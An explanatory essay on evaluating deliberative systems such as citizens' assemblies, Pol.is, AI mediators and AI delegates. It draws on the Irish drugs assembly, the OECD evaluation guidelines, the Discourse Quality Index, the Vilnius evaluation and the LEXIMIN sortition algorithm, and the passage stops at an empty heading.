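# How to judge deliberative systems: representation, aggregation and the revision of views

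## What does a deliberative system do, and what can it be judged on?

In a deliberative system, people, or agents acting for them, reach a collective position by exchanging reasons. Much of the research on such systems concerns what political scientists call mini-publics, groups chosen at least partly by lottery to learn about a public question, discuss it and give a judgement. Selection by lottery is called sortition, and organisers usually add quotas for age, gender, region and similar traits so that the group resembles the population.

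A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, often with about 50 to 150 members, that meets over several sessions and writes recommendations. British Columbia convened one on its electoral system in 2004, and France convened one of 150 members on carbon emissions in 2019. The American political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which ends in a survey instead of a report. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, receives balanced information, discusses the issue and answers the questionnaire again.

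### One assembly, from invitation to report

In February 2023 both houses of the Irish parliament voted to set up a citizens' assembly to recommend changes in law, policy and practice that would significantly reduce the harm illicit drugs cause. According to the *Final report of the Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use* (Dillon, 2024), the organisers invited 20,000 randomly chosen households and, from the people who agreed to be considered, picked 99 who reflected the country's spread of age, gender, social class and region. Members had to be adults living in Ireland but did not have to be citizens. Serving politicians and lobbyists could not join. The hundredth member was the appointed chair, Paul Reid, the former head of the health service.

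The assembly met over six weekends between April and October. The Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use (2024) reports 130 speakers, almost 800 public submissions and almost 250 hours of roundtable discussion across all tables. Members visited drug services and heard from doctors, police, judges and people who had been through addiction. A typical session began with presentations, followed by roundtable discussion and then questions to the speakers. The fourth weekend included a workshop on five ways the law could treat possession for personal use: keep the present law, divert first offenders to a health service, adopt a comprehensive health-led response, tolerate possession without any referral, or legalise and regulate drugs.

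Voting took up the last weekend. The secretariat had drafted ballot questions from the members' stated priorities, and the members reworded the questions and the explanatory notes before voting in secret. Two members, drawn by lot from volunteers, watched over the count. The 41 statements produced 36 recommendations, most with broad support.

Cannabis was the exception. Members ranked the five legal options, and the tellers then eliminated the least popular option at each stage and passed its ballot papers to whichever remaining option stood next on them. The Citizens' Assembly published these figures for the 86 valid papers:

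| Option for cannabis | First count | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legalisation and regulation | 36 | 36 | 38 | 38 |
| Comprehensive health-led response | 23 | 25 | 32 | 39 |
| Present law | 10 | 13 | 13 | out |
| Tolerance | 9 | 9 | out | |
| Limited health diversion | 8 | out | | |
| Papers with no further preference | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Legalisation led until the final count and lost by one vote.

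The Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use sent its report to parliament in December 2023 and published it in January 2024. Its recommendations are advisory, but the terms of reference oblige parliament to refer the report to a committee and debate the committee's conclusions. They also oblige the government to respond to every recommendation and give a timetable for those it accepts.

### Reasoning among equals, and counting

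An opinion poll would have been cheaper and quicker, and could have covered far more people. The case for deliberation instead comes largely from two philosophers. Jürgen Habermas argued in *Between Facts and Norms* that laws can claim legitimacy only if all citizens could assent to them in a properly constituted process of discussion. Joshua Cohen argued in his 1989 essay *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* that an outcome's legitimacy depends on whether equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on it. "Equals" here means that anyone may put forward a proposal or an objection, and that a proposal should succeed on the reasons for it, regardless of the proposer's wealth or standing.

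On a purely aggregative view, democracy only requires a fair rule for adding up people's existing preferences. A preference based on a misunderstanding then counts as much as one that has survived objections, and the procedure gives people no opportunity to find out which kind they hold. On the deliberative view, providing that opportunity is the main purpose, and discussion is supposed to change preferences before anyone counts them.

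Deliberative systems still need to count votes, because discussion can end in disagreement. The Irish members heard the same evidence for six months and still split 39 to 38. Cohen accepted a majority vote in such cases, but he expected people who had honestly looked for reasons acceptable to all to vote differently from people who had not.

The standard that Habermas and Cohen set depends on what people *could* agree to, which no observer can determine from a tally. An evaluator has to use observable evidence of who took part and what they contributed, how the system combined those contributions into a result, and whether any views changed along the way.

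### Three questions about any design

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) sorts these traces under three headings, which it applies to every kind of deliberative system. Representation is how individual perspectives enter the system, aggregation is how the system combines them into a collective output, and revision is how that output changes as individual perspectives change.

Low and colleagues compare five systems in these terms. Two are the citizens' assembly and Pol.is, an online platform where participants post short statements and vote on one another's. The third is the Habermas Machine, which drafts a group statement from participants' written opinions. It represents AI mediators, systems that summarise or combine the contributions of people who take part themselves. The fourth is simulation, which may have no participants, only persona agents. These are language models given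 a description of a real or invented person, and they answer as that person would. The fifth is Habermolt, which Low and colleagues built. Each Habermolt user has an AI delegate, an agent that takes part in deliberations on that user's behalf. The table below adapts their comparison and adds the ballots of the Irish case.

| System | How views enter | How they are combined | What can change, and how |
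|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Members speak in facilitated discussion; written submissions come in | Facilitated agreement and drafting, with ballots in Ireland, produce a report | Members' positions, through discussion |
| Pol.is | Participants write statements and vote on those of others | Software groups people by voting pattern and draws a map of opinion | The map, as new votes and statements arrive |
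| AI mediator | Participants write their opinions | A language model drafts statements and a voting rule picks one | The draft, after participants criticise it |
| Simulation | A model generates answers from a profile, survey or interview | A voting rule or a statistic runs over the generated answers | The simulated population, when researchers alter the descriptions and run it again |
| AI delegates | An agent interviews its user and writes an opinion for them | Agents write and rank candidate statements and a voting rule picks one | Whatever the agent wrote, when the user edits it |

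The systems differ most in how people's views enter them. Members of an assembly and users of Pol.is or an AI mediator speak, write or vote for themselves. The people a simulation imitates usually cannot see what it attributes to them or object to it. AI delegates fall between these cases, because a real person supplies the material and can inspect the result but is often absent when the delegate acts.

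The systems also produce different kinds of output. A Pol.is map can show a population split into hostile camps and still fully succeed as a map, whereas a mediator that offers one text as the group's position has to find something the camps can share. The tradeoff is that Pol.is collects less detailed material. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that tools built around discrete statements and votes can miss the reasoning behind people's positions.

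The comparison has one gap that matters for mini-publics. Under representation, Low and colleagues list what assembly members say and submit, but not the lottery that selected them. Leaving out selection makes sense for a platform open to anyone who signs up. But when 99 people are meant to represent a country, how they were chosen matters as much as what they contribute, so "representation" has to cover both.

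### Adding a standard

Each entry in the comparison describes a design without evaluating it. For example, "Members vote in secret by ranking the options" describes how views are combined, but anyone who wants to know whether the method is good still has to say what it should achieve.

The choice of standard can reverse the result, as the cannabis ballot shows. If the best option is the one with the most first preferences, legalisation should have won by thirteen votes. If it is the one still ahead after weaker options are eliminated and their supporters' next choices are counted, the health-led response won by one. If a recommendation should have the backing of more than half of those who cast a valid vote, neither option qualified, because the health-led response's 39 votes were only about 45 per cent of the 86 valid papers.

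Representation can also be judged by different standards. The assembly's report says that its 99 members precisely matched the census profile, which made the group highly representative in age, gender and place of residence. That is a strong result by a demographic standard. Someone who wants the assembly to mirror the range of opinion about drugs would need other evidence, because a census does not measure attitudes to drugs, and people with strong feelings on the subject may have been more willing to give up six weekends for it.

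A group can change its views because it heard a better argument or because one confident person dominated the discussion. It can also have excellent reasons for keeping its views, so revision should not be treated as good in itself.

Low and colleagues had to set their own standards to assess Habermolt. For representation, they measured how varied the agents' opinions were, while acknowledging that variety is an imperfect sign of faithfulness. For aggregation, they asked whether the winning statement suited the agents' users and whether a policymaker could use it as a basis for drafting. For revision, they counted how often users changed anything. These standards are reasonable, but another evaluator could choose different ones and judge the same platform differently.

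### Changed minds and corrected records

Revision can mean opinion change or correction, which look alike to an outside observer. In opinion change, a person adopts a different view. In correction, the person's view stays the same, and someone alters a record, an agent's statement or a collective output to match it.

The last weekend of the Irish assembly offers an example of each. Adrian, a member from County Longford, told The Journal (*'There is no time to waste'*) that he had come without strong views on drug policy and that what he had learned had changed his mind. Testimony from people who were caught up in the justice system over drugs when they were young had affected him most, and he now favoured a health-led approach. This is opinion change, though perhaps closer to forming an opinion than to reversing one.

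After the cannabis vote, another member complained to the chair that nobody had explained the ballot properly and that a number of people had marked a single option instead of ranking several. The Irish Times' *Funding to residential drug treatment should increase as alternative to custody* (2023) also quotes a member speaking of "some confusion" over the vote. If the complaint was right, some ballots did not record what the voters thought, and a fresh ballot could have changed the result without changing anybody's mind. Marking only legalisation made no difference, since that option stayed in to the end. The missing rankings mattered on the nine ballots whose marked options had all been eliminated, because the vote was decided by a margin of one. The chair rejected the argument because Irish elections use the same system, and the count stood. The ballots alone cannot show who was right,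 because a blank left through misunderstanding looks the same as a deliberate refusal to rank.

The two kinds of revision call for different responses. After a change of mind, the earlier record is still a true account of what the person used to think, whereas a misstatement was wrong from the start, and any collective output that drew on it may be wrong too. Whenever a user rewrites an opinion that an AI delegate submitted for them, either the agent misrepresented them or they changed their mind, and Low and colleagues concede that their platform cannot tell which. They propose asking the user when they make the edit, with options such as "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind".

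Without that information, a count of revisions is almost impossible to interpret. Frequent edits could mean that deliberation is changing people's minds or that the agents are bad at their job. The five-system comparison has the same weakness, because it compares changes in assembly members' own positions with changes in text that an agent wrote on Habermolt.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Even when people agree on the standards, a system that does well on one criterion tends to do worse on another. The best-known explanation is Fishkin's trilemma between political equality, in which everyone's voice or vote counts the same; mass participation, in which as many people as possible take part; and deliberation, in which participants think the issue through. Existing institutions achieve at most two of these.

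Tessler and colleagues give an example of each shortfall. A large-scale vote is equal and inclusive but does not require anyone to weigh the issue. Online forums are open to large numbers of people and may contain real argument, but unequal access and organised interests skew who gets heard. Deliberative polls give everyone in the sample an equal voice and serious discussion, but they are hard to extend beyond the sample.

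The trilemma arises mostly because deliberation takes time. The Irish assembly needed six weekends, a professional team of facilitators and 130 speakers for 99 members. Adrian still thought that six sessions were too few for such complex decisions. He may well have been right, but each added weekend makes the invitation harder to accept for people with shift work or small children, and members received only a nominal payment. Tessler and colleagues note that people with more time and resources can therefore end up over-represented in assemblies and deliberative polls. So more deliberation can reduce equality as well as participation, and quotas correct this only for the traits that the organisers thought to include.

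The trilemma is a generalisation from the institutions tried so far, not a proven theorem, and much of the interest in AI for deliberation comes from the hope of loosening it. An AI mediator can combine far more contributions than a human facilitator could, but Low and colleagues point out that participants still have to read, write and come back, so human attention is still the limit. AI delegates relax that limit by taking part on people's behalf. The agents then exchange reasons mostly with each other, and Low and colleagues leave open whether this changes the views of the people the agents represent.

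## How are citizens' assemblies evaluated in practice?

By 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had identified close to 600 citizens' assemblies, juries and similar processes, but outsiders had examined few of them. According to the OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021), the most common form of evaluation was asking participants what they thought (67 per cent). Academic analysis accounted for 17 per cent and independent evaluation for 7 per cent. The guidelines set out a common minimum standard, which evaluators can extend to suit the case.

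### Three stages and eighteen criteria

The guidelines group their criteria by stage of the assembly. "Process design integrity" concerns what organisers decide before the members meet. Its six criteria cover the assembly's purpose, the wording of its question, the fit between design and purpose, outside comment on the design, openness about rules and funding, and the selection of members. "Deliberative experience" has nine criteria for the meetings, including the quality of the evidence and the members' privacy. "Pathways to impact" has three criteria for what happens to the recommendations and the members afterwards.

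The OECD lists statements under each criterion for the evaluator to check. Some are easy to verify, such as whether the authority published the assembly's report, but others need a good deal of interpretation, such as "members approached the process with open-mindedness". The guidelines attach no weights or pass marks, so two evaluators could agree on every observation and still disagree about whether an assembly was good enough.

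Evaluators can gather evidence in eight ways. A confidential survey of members is the recommended minimum. Evaluators can also survey organisers or the public, interview people involved, and review documents, for instance to compare the members with census data. Media reviews and policy analysis help to trace the assembly's influence. The OECD considers direct observation essential for judging the discussion, especially equal opportunity to speak, respect and quality of judgement, but warns that too many observers can disturb a small group.

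Sorting the criteria under representation, aggregation and revision shows where the guidelines are detailed and where they are thin.

| What the criterion concerns | OECD criteria |
|---|---|
| Representation | Representativeness and inclusiveness; neutral and inclusive facilitation; equal opportunity to speak |
| Aggregation | Free decision-making and response; transparent online tools, where members vote with them |
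| Revision | Breadth and clarity of evidence; quality of judgement; perceived knowledge gains; respect and mutual comprehension |
| None of the three | Purpose; framing; suitable design; outside involvement in the design; transparency and governance; privacy; influential recommendations; response and follow-up; member aftercare |

Aggregation gets the least attention. The OECD guidelines require the decision to be free of coercion and to follow a democratic rule, such as consensus, majority rule or ranking. The elimination count used in the Irish cannabis ballot met this requirement, but so would a count of first preferences, which would have picked a different winner. The guidelines also require two safeguards for correction: members must have the final say over the wording and be free to add a minority report.

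Half of the criteria fit none of the three headings. Several are preconditions, such as a neutral question, since a leading one can spoil the work of even a perfectly selected group. Government response is different because it depends on the government's conduct, not the assembly's. Members could be representative, reason well and vote by a sound method, and a minister could still ignore their report. The whole exercise would then have failed, but a single overall score would not show whether the assembly or the government was at fault.

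### Scoring what people say

Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) developed the Discourse Quality Index in *Measuring Political Deliberation* because they wanted a firmer measure than impressions of "quality of judgement". They derived it from Habermas's account of how people should argue. Coders divide a transcript into speeches, counting even an interruption as a speech, and score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done.

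Suppose shopkeepers have asked an assembly on city transport to leave Station Street open to private cars. A member then says, without interruption, "We should close Station Street to private cars. Cars block the buses there, so without them the buses would run on time for people too poor to own a car. The shopkeepers are right that some of their customers drive. We could keep a few short-stay spaces at each end."

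| Category | Scale | Score and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 interrupted; 1 normal | 1: she speaks freely |
| Level of justification | 0 no reason; 1 a reason without a clear link; 2 one complete argument; 3 two or more | 2: she explains how the closure would help |
| Content of justification | 0 group interests; 1 neutral; 2a greatest good of the greatest number; 2b help for the worst off | 0 and 2b: she mentions shopkeepers and appeals to the needs of the poor |
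| Respect for groups the policy would help | 0 only negative; 1 implicit; 2 explicit | 1: she says nothing good or bad about people without cars |
| Respect for others' demands | 0 to 2, as above | 1: she does not comment on the shopkeepers' request itself |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 ignored; 1 degraded; 2 neutral; 3 valued | 3: she concedes that they have a point |
| Constructive politics | 0 holds position; 1 compromise for another agenda; 2 compromise on this agenda | 2: she offers short-stay spaces |

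A speech can receive several codes for content, which is why she gets both 0 and 2b.

Steenbergen and colleagues tested the index on a five-hour debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons in 1998. Two of them separately coded 56 speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5 per cent. Agreement was lowest, at 73 per cent, on the level of justification, which requires coders to judge whether an argument is complete. These are good results, but the coders had helped to design the index and knew exactly what each category was for. A harder test would use coders who had no part in the design and worked only from the instructions.

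It is less clear that the categories add up to one quantity. All 56 speeches received the normal score for participation and none offered a compromise, so neither category could distinguish better speeches from worse ones. Scores for respect for demands tended to fall as scores in the other categories rose, although only nine speeches had all the scores needed for that comparison. Steenbergen and colleagues therefore built a three-part index from the level of justification, respect for groups, and a single point for any appeal to the common good. The index runs from 0 to 6, and the Commons average was 3.98. The Station Street speech scores 4, and would still score 4 without its last two sentences, in which the speaker acknowledges an objection and tries to answer it.

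Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), in *Conclusion and research outlook*, accept that reliable coding does not prove that the index measures what philosophers mean by deliberation. Interpreting a score also requires a standard, and Bächtiger and Lindell note that research has not established a threshold for high or low quality.

The categories also fit parliaments better than assemblies. Members who never speak aren't scored, so an assembly dominated by five articulate people can score very well. A conclusion backed only by an illustration counts as inferior justification, and personal testimony that makes no demand receives no score at all. Yet Adrian, the Irish member who changed his mind about drugs, said that this kind of testimony had affected him most.

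The scores also do not show who was persuaded, because every category describes the speaker. The Station Street speech would be coded the same way whether it changed six people's minds or none. Steenbergen and colleagues deliberately left out sincerity because coders cannot observe a speaker's true preferences, so a lobbyist's polished performance can score as well as an honest argument. Evidence about persuasion has to come from the members' own views, which are the starting point for a later instrument, the Deliberative Reason Index.

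### Judging the whole event

John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and Meghan Kelly take a broader approach in their 2012 chapter *Evaluating Deliberative Public Events and Projects*. They ask whether the design had integrity, whether the participants deliberated and reached a sound judgement, and whether their conclusions or actions had influence. They also consider longer-term effects on public life, such as changes in citizens' confidence or officials' attitudes. The similarity to the OECD's three stages reflects Gastil's involvement in the guidelines. He sat on their advisory group, and the OECD thanks him for comprehensive editorial and strategic advice.

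Gastil describes deliberation as having an analytic side and a social side. A group has to gather information, identify the values at stake, consider a range of solutions and weigh their pros and cons. Its members also need to understand and respect one another and have adequate opportunity to speak. Much of this cannot be judged from any single speech. If every speaker on Station Street gave complete reasons but nobody asked what the closure would cost, the Discourse Quality Index would not show a problem, but an evaluator using Gastil's framework would notice the omission.

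The broader approach has practical advantages, but it depends more on the evaluator's judgement, since "considered a range of solutions" is harder to code than "gave one complete reason". *Did They Deliberate?* (2013) applies a framework of this kind to the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of voters studies a proposed law and writes a statement for the rest of the electorate. One of its aims was to produce results that public officials could understand, and these were more useful to them than a table of correlations between speech codes would have been. The index is probably better for studying a debate in detail, but a government deciding whether to hold another assembly also needs to know about recruitment, evidence and follow-up.

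### Vilnius, 2025

Lithuania's first citizens' assembly with members chosen by lot met in Vilnius between September and December 2025. It discussed how to get residents across the city to use public transport, walk or cycle more often. In *Vilnius City Citizens' Assembly Evaluation Report*, Bortkevičiūtė and Petronytė-Urbonavičienė (2026) describe their independent evaluation, which they based on the OECD's three stages. The city and DemocracyNext, an international organisation that had supported the assembly, commissioned the evaluation.

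The two researchers, both at Vilnius University, surveyed members at the first, fourth and fifth of the five working sessions and received 38, 33 and 32 responses. Members put a personal number on each form so the researchers could follow individuals without learning their names. The researchers also reviewed documents and conducted 48 interviews, 22 with members and the rest with organisers, facilitators, volunteers, observers, decision-makers and others. A polling company surveyed 1,000 residents before the assembly and 1,001 after. The researchers attended the whole programme but did not use observation as a formal method, so their findings about respect and equal speaking rest mainly on what people told them.

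Vilnius sent invitations to 13,000 addresses for its citizens' assembly, and 731 people registered. Organisers picked 54, of whom 43 agreed to take part. There was no reserve list, and attendance fell from 34 at the first session to 27 at the fourth and 28 at the last. The *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Vilnius Citizens' Assembly* (2026) reports that only 17 of the 39 people who came at least once attended every session. Young people were under-represented. Residents who mainly drive were less prominent in the discussions, which is a serious gap because the assembly was about reducing car use.

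Members were nevertheless very positive. In the surveys, 94 per cent felt free to disagree, 91 per cent considered the facilitators impartial and 91 per cent thought the recommendations as a whole reflected their own views. However, 47 per cent said they had too little time for drafting, and many regretted that good early ideas had disappeared as the small drafting groups changed membership. On one recommendation, the electronic voting system recorded more votes than there were members in the room, and the organisers repeated the vote.

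Probably the least flattering result is that the share of members who agreed that citizens' assemblies should decide issues of national importance fell from 66 per cent at the start to 44 per cent at the end. Support for assemblies deciding local matters fell from 61 to 56 per cent. The size of the national fall is uncertain because the samples were small, with about 25 of 38 people agreeing at the start and 14 of 32 at the end, and the two groups were not exactly the same people. The reason for the fall is also uncertain. Members may have been disappointed by this assembly, or they may have enjoyed it and learned how hard it is for a few dozen residents to master a subject in five Saturdays. Since 97 per cent still wanted assemblies on other topics, many may have come to prefer that assemblies advise rather than decide.

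More damagingly, some members, facilitators and observers said in interviews that they thought the city had used the assembly mainly to legitimise decisions it was already considering. By April 2026 the municipality had accepted all 24 recommendations, nine of them in part. This looks excellent on the OECD's criterion for government response, but it can't show whether the critics were right. Bortkevičiūtė and Petronytė-Urbonavičienė found that some recommendations closely matched the city's existing strategic plan, and a city can easily accept advice to do what it had already planned. An evaluator would need to know what the city would have done without the assembly.

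The evidence on whether members revised their views is also mixed. In the survey, 57 per cent said that they had changed their views. In interviews, members more often said that they had learned more and broadened their outlook while keeping their basic beliefs, and many had supported sustainable transport before they arrived. The survey question did not distinguish between learning more and changing one's mind, so the survey results alone probably greatly overstate how many minds the assembly changed.

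### Who answers the questions, and who asks them

*Assessing the effectiveness of climate assemblies* (2025) draws 94 criteria and indicators from 12 existing approaches, but criticises evaluation in practice as ad hoc and focused mainly on participants' satisfaction. Satisfaction is worth measuring, because members are the best source on whether they felt ignored or bullied, and it is part of the first research question in the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*. But friendly staff, good food and interesting company raise satisfaction whether or not anyone reasoned well. Members also have little to compare the assembly with, because it is often their first, as the OECD points out.

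Members are in a particularly weak position to detect that someone has steered them. In Vilnius the organisers had the municipal transport enterprise, JUDU, present a second time because members had asked for more information. The evaluators saw a risk of bias or steering, but members played it down and said they felt free to disagree with the solutions JUDU presented. They may well have been right, but members who had been successfully steered would have said the same. Testing for steering would require evidence beyond members' impressions, such as a comparison of JUDU's proposals with the changes made to the draft recommendations after the presentation.

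Dropout also biases the results, since people who leave because an assembly is dull or badly run are less likely to fill in its final questionnaire. The Vilnius evaluators tried to reduce this bias by letting absent members respond later, but the final questionnaire still had six fewer respondents than the first.

Standard wording at least makes evaluations easier to compare. DemocracyNext's *Sample Assembly Member questionnaire for Evaluation* strongly advises keeping the exact wording and asking some questions both before and after the assembly. In Vilnius, researchers detected the fall in support to 44 per cent only because they had asked the same question at both points.

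Who evaluates an assembly matters as much as which questions they ask. The OECD considers evaluators independent if they have no conflict of interest on the policy, play no part in designing or running the process, and can work independently of those who do. They can be in-house if they meet these conditions. Actual arrangements vary a lot. Jasperse, de Zeeuw and Teule (2025), in *Evaluation report*, assess the 2024 assembly in the Dutch province of Drenthe, partly to find out whether assemblies could be a valuable tool for the provincial parliament. All three give email addresses at that parliament or the province, so they were assessing a project of their own institution, though this does not make their findings wrong.

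The assembly in Dunfermline, Scotland, in early 2026 is a less obvious case. Vives and Goni (2026) evaluated it through the consulting arm of the London School of Economics (LSE) in *Dunfermline New City Assembly Final Evaluation Report*. Their fieldwork was in one respect stronger than that of the Vilnius study, with about 28 hours of direct observation and 27 members who answered both the first and the last survey. But the Electoral Reform Society, which commissioned the report, had also supported the assembly and engaged its lead facilitator. The LSE's *Evaluation of the Dunfermline New City Assembly* adds that researchers and organisers worked together during the weekends to improve the process. This was presumably good for the members, but it meant that the final report assessed a process the evaluators had helped to shape, which the OECD's definition rules out.

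The Vilnius evaluation came closer to the definition, though the municipality and DemocracyNext approved the list of criteria before the work began. Commissioners have a reasonable interest in what they are paying for, and the published report contains plenty that must have been unwelcome to them. Leaving the criteria to an outside committee would still be safer. The OECD suggests an oversight committee with external members for large assemblies, together with peer review.

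### Judging the system instead of the forum

Even a thorough, independent evaluation of an assembly can miss what matters most about it, because much of its influence depends on people who did not take part. Smith, in *Ensuring citizens' assemblies land*, observes that assemblies have had meaningful effects where authorities also prepared to receive the recommendations.

The systemic approach to deliberative democracy starts from this dependence. *Deliberative Systems* (2012), edited by John Parkinson and Jane Mansbridge, treats parliaments, courts, the media, campaign groups, mini-publics and everyday conversation as parts of one system. Its opening chapter, which Mansbridge wrote with seven colleagues, gives the system three goals: to produce well-informed and considered decisions, to encourage mutual respect among citizens, and to include people on equal terms. A part that does badly on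 one of these goals can still improve the whole system. For example, a noisy, one-sided protest would score very low on the Discourse Quality Index, but it may force parliament to discuss people it had overlooked.

This can make an assembly look better or worse. The weak voice of drivers in Vilnius would matter less if drivers were already well heard in the city council and the press. But an assembly with excellent discussions could do harm if officials used it to avoid arguing with elected councillors. A survey of members would not reveal either of these things.

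In a 2015 article, *Deliberation, Democracy, and the Systemic Turn*, David Owen and Graham Smith objected to the systemic approach. If the parts can make up for one another's failings, a system might count as deliberative even when hardly any citizens reason together. Experts and politicians could supply the arguments and protesters the missing concerns, while everyone else only voted. Owen and Smith also worry that the approach excuses contempt or manipulation whenever it has useful effects later. They want to keep attention on whether citizens get to reason with one another as equals.

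Defenders can reply that including people on equal terms is one of the system's functions, so a country in which only an elite deliberates would fail by the systemic standard. They can also argue that millions of people cannot all deliberate together, so some division of labour is unavoidable. This answers the most extreme case, but much of the objection remains, because a system can include people's concerns without including them in the reasoning. For example, a city could survey its drivers and cyclists every month and take both sets of answers seriously without any driver ever having to answer a cyclist.

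The systemic approach is also much harder to apply than a checklist, because it covers a whole city or country. The Vilnius surveys of residents illustrate what the evidence might look like. After the assembly, 24 per cent of residents had heard of citizens' assemblies as a way to take part in decisions, 10 points more than before. Trust in municipal institutions was also 10 points higher among these residents than among those who had not heard of assemblies. But Bortkevičiūtė and Petronytė-Urbonavičienė found that trust had changed in much the same way in both groups over the period, so the gap can't simply be credited to the assembly.

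## When does a randomly selected group represent the public?

In Vilnius, 13,000 invitations brought 731 registrations, a response rate of 5.6 per cent. That is slightly above the average rates of 2 to 5 per cent reported in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). People who accept are unusually willing to give up several weekends, and they often differ from the public in other ways too.

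### From invitation to panel

Selection usually has two stages. Organisers first invite a large random sample of the population. Those who accept form a pool of volunteers and state their age, education and other traits. Organisers then draw the panel from this pool in a second lottery, using quotas that set a minimum and maximum number of members with each trait. For example, a panel of 40 might need 19 to 21 women.

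Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021), in *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?*, give unusually full recruitment figures for the French assembly of 2019. The recruiters generated 300,000 random telephone numbers and contacted 96,500 working ones. Of the people contacted, 11,400 responded and 4,100 (about 4 per cent) expressed interest. The recruiters selected 191 people, including substitutes, and 159 came to the first session.

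Organisers can also adjust who receives invitations. For Climate Assembly UK, which had 108 members, organisers sent 30,000 letters in late 2019. They sent 80 per cent to households across the country and 20 per cent to households in the most deprived areas, where they expected fewer replies. In some countries organisers must first choose which towns to write to. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops methods for this step, using data from the German assembly on nutrition. One requirement is that, among the towns contacted, larger towns receive at least as many letters as smaller ones.

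If nobody could refuse, a large enough random sample would match the population on every characteristic, including ones nobody thought to measure. But people can refuse, which biases the sample on anything connected with willingness to take part. Quotas can secure the right number of people without a degree, for example, but the ones who volunteer may still differ from those who decline.

A randomly selected group can differ from the public in its political views. Coxcoon (2024), in *Are local Climate Assemblies politically representative of the macro-public they represent*, surveyed members of the climate assembly in Herefordshire, England, and found significantly fewer Conservative voters than would match the county's politics. Conservatives also volunteered for three later climate panels less often than supporters of left-leaning parties did.

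One remedy is a quota on attitudes. *Can citizens' assemblies save our ailing democracies?*, an article by political scientists in The Loop, argues that organisers need attitudinal as well as demographic data. Climate Assembly UK used a poll to set a quota on concern about climate change. About 14 per cent of the population were "not very" or "not at all" concerned, as were 17 per cent of those selected. The French organisers decided against such a quota. Fabre and colleagues explain that it is difficult to find population figures for attitudes as reliable as a census. Even with good figures, the quota covers only the answer to one question, and an unconcerned person who volunteers for a climate assembly probably differs from most unconcerned people.

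### Resemblance against equal chances

Quotas also give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose organisers invite 2,000 graduates and 2,000 non-graduates, and 4 per cent of the graduates and 1 per cent of the non-graduates accept. The pool then contains 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates. A simple lottery for a panel of ten would give each volunteer a 10 per cent chance, but the typical panel would have eight graduates. If the organisers require five of each, every graduate has a 5 in 80 (6.25 per cent) chance and every non-graduate has a 5 in 20 (25 per cent) chance.

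A graduate in the pool could reasonably complain, but the organisers could reply that they invited 2,000 people from each group and chose five from each, so the average chance was 0.25 per cent in both groups. Whether the selection treats people equally depends on whether one counts everyone invited or only those who said yes. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) sets out an approach that aims for fair chances across the wider population. Flanigan and colleagues considered its assumptions incompatible with current practice, and their 2021 method tries to equalise chances within the pool.

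Filling quotas by lottery is easy when they cover a single trait, because the organisers can hold a separate lottery for each group. Real assemblies set quotas on several traits at once, and a person who helps to meet one quota may use up a scarce place in another. Usually an enormous number of possible panels would meet all the quotas, and different ways of choosing among them can give the same volunteer very different chances of being selected.

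### Raising the lowest chance

Older selection programs added members one at a time, choosing at random among people whose selection seemed unlikely to lead to a broken quota later. These programs usually found a valid panel, which is a hard computational problem, but nobody controlled each person's chance of being selected. LEXIMIN, an algorithm by Flanigan and colleagues, calculates those chances before choosing a panel. It assigns a probability to each panel in a set of valid panels, then draws one panel according to those probabilities.

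In a small example, ten people volunteer for two places, which must go to one woman and one man, and to one graduate and one non-graduate. The pool has six graduate women, two non-graduate men, one non-graduate woman and one graduate man. A graduate woman can serve only with a non-graduate man, which allows 12 pairs. The only other valid pair is the non-graduate woman with the graduate man.

| Volunteers | Chance each, if all 13 pairs are equally likely | Chance each under LEXIMIN |
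|---|---|---|
| 6 graduate women | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| 2 non-graduate men | 46.2% | 42.9% |
| 1 non-graduate woman | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| 1 graduate man | 7.7% | 14.3% |

LEXIMIN first makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, which here means drawing the thirteenth pair one time in seven. Drawing it more often would push each graduate woman's chance below one in seven. The remaining draws could still be split unevenly between the two non-graduate men, with one man getting nearly all of them. LEXIMIN therefore raises the next-lowest chance as far as it can, then the one after that, which gives each man a three-in-seven chance.

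No computer could list all the valid panels for a real assembly, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for the panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it and recalculates. When the search finds a panel that is already in the set, the lottery is provably as fair as any lottery over all valid panels. A relatively small set is enough because the measure of fairness depends only on each person's chance of being selected.

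Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the program that the Sortition Foundation, a British recruiter of assemblies, had used before. They had data from ten real pools recruited by six organisations in Europe and North America. Four of them show the range of results:

| Pool and panel | Average chance | Lowest chance under LEGACY | Lowest chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from 250 | 8.0% | at most 0.17% | 4.0% |
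| 110 from 1,727 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 170 from 342 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 24 from 70 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

LEXIMIN was fairer than LEGACY in all ten pools, and substantially fairer in all but the pool of 70, where the quotas were loose. Under LEGACY, between 13 and 56 per cent of each pool had a lower chance of being selected than LEXIMIN gave to anyone.

The people whom LEGACY almost never chose tended to have several over-represented traits at once. Flanigan and colleagues show that, unlike the graduates in the example above, these people could not have made up for this by volunteering more often. In a typical pool, the least likely volunteer had less than a hundredth of the average chance of being chosen. Such people would have to volunteer a hundred times as often as the average citizen to compensate, which is impossible when 2 to 5 per cent of people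 accept.

### Honest answers and visible draws

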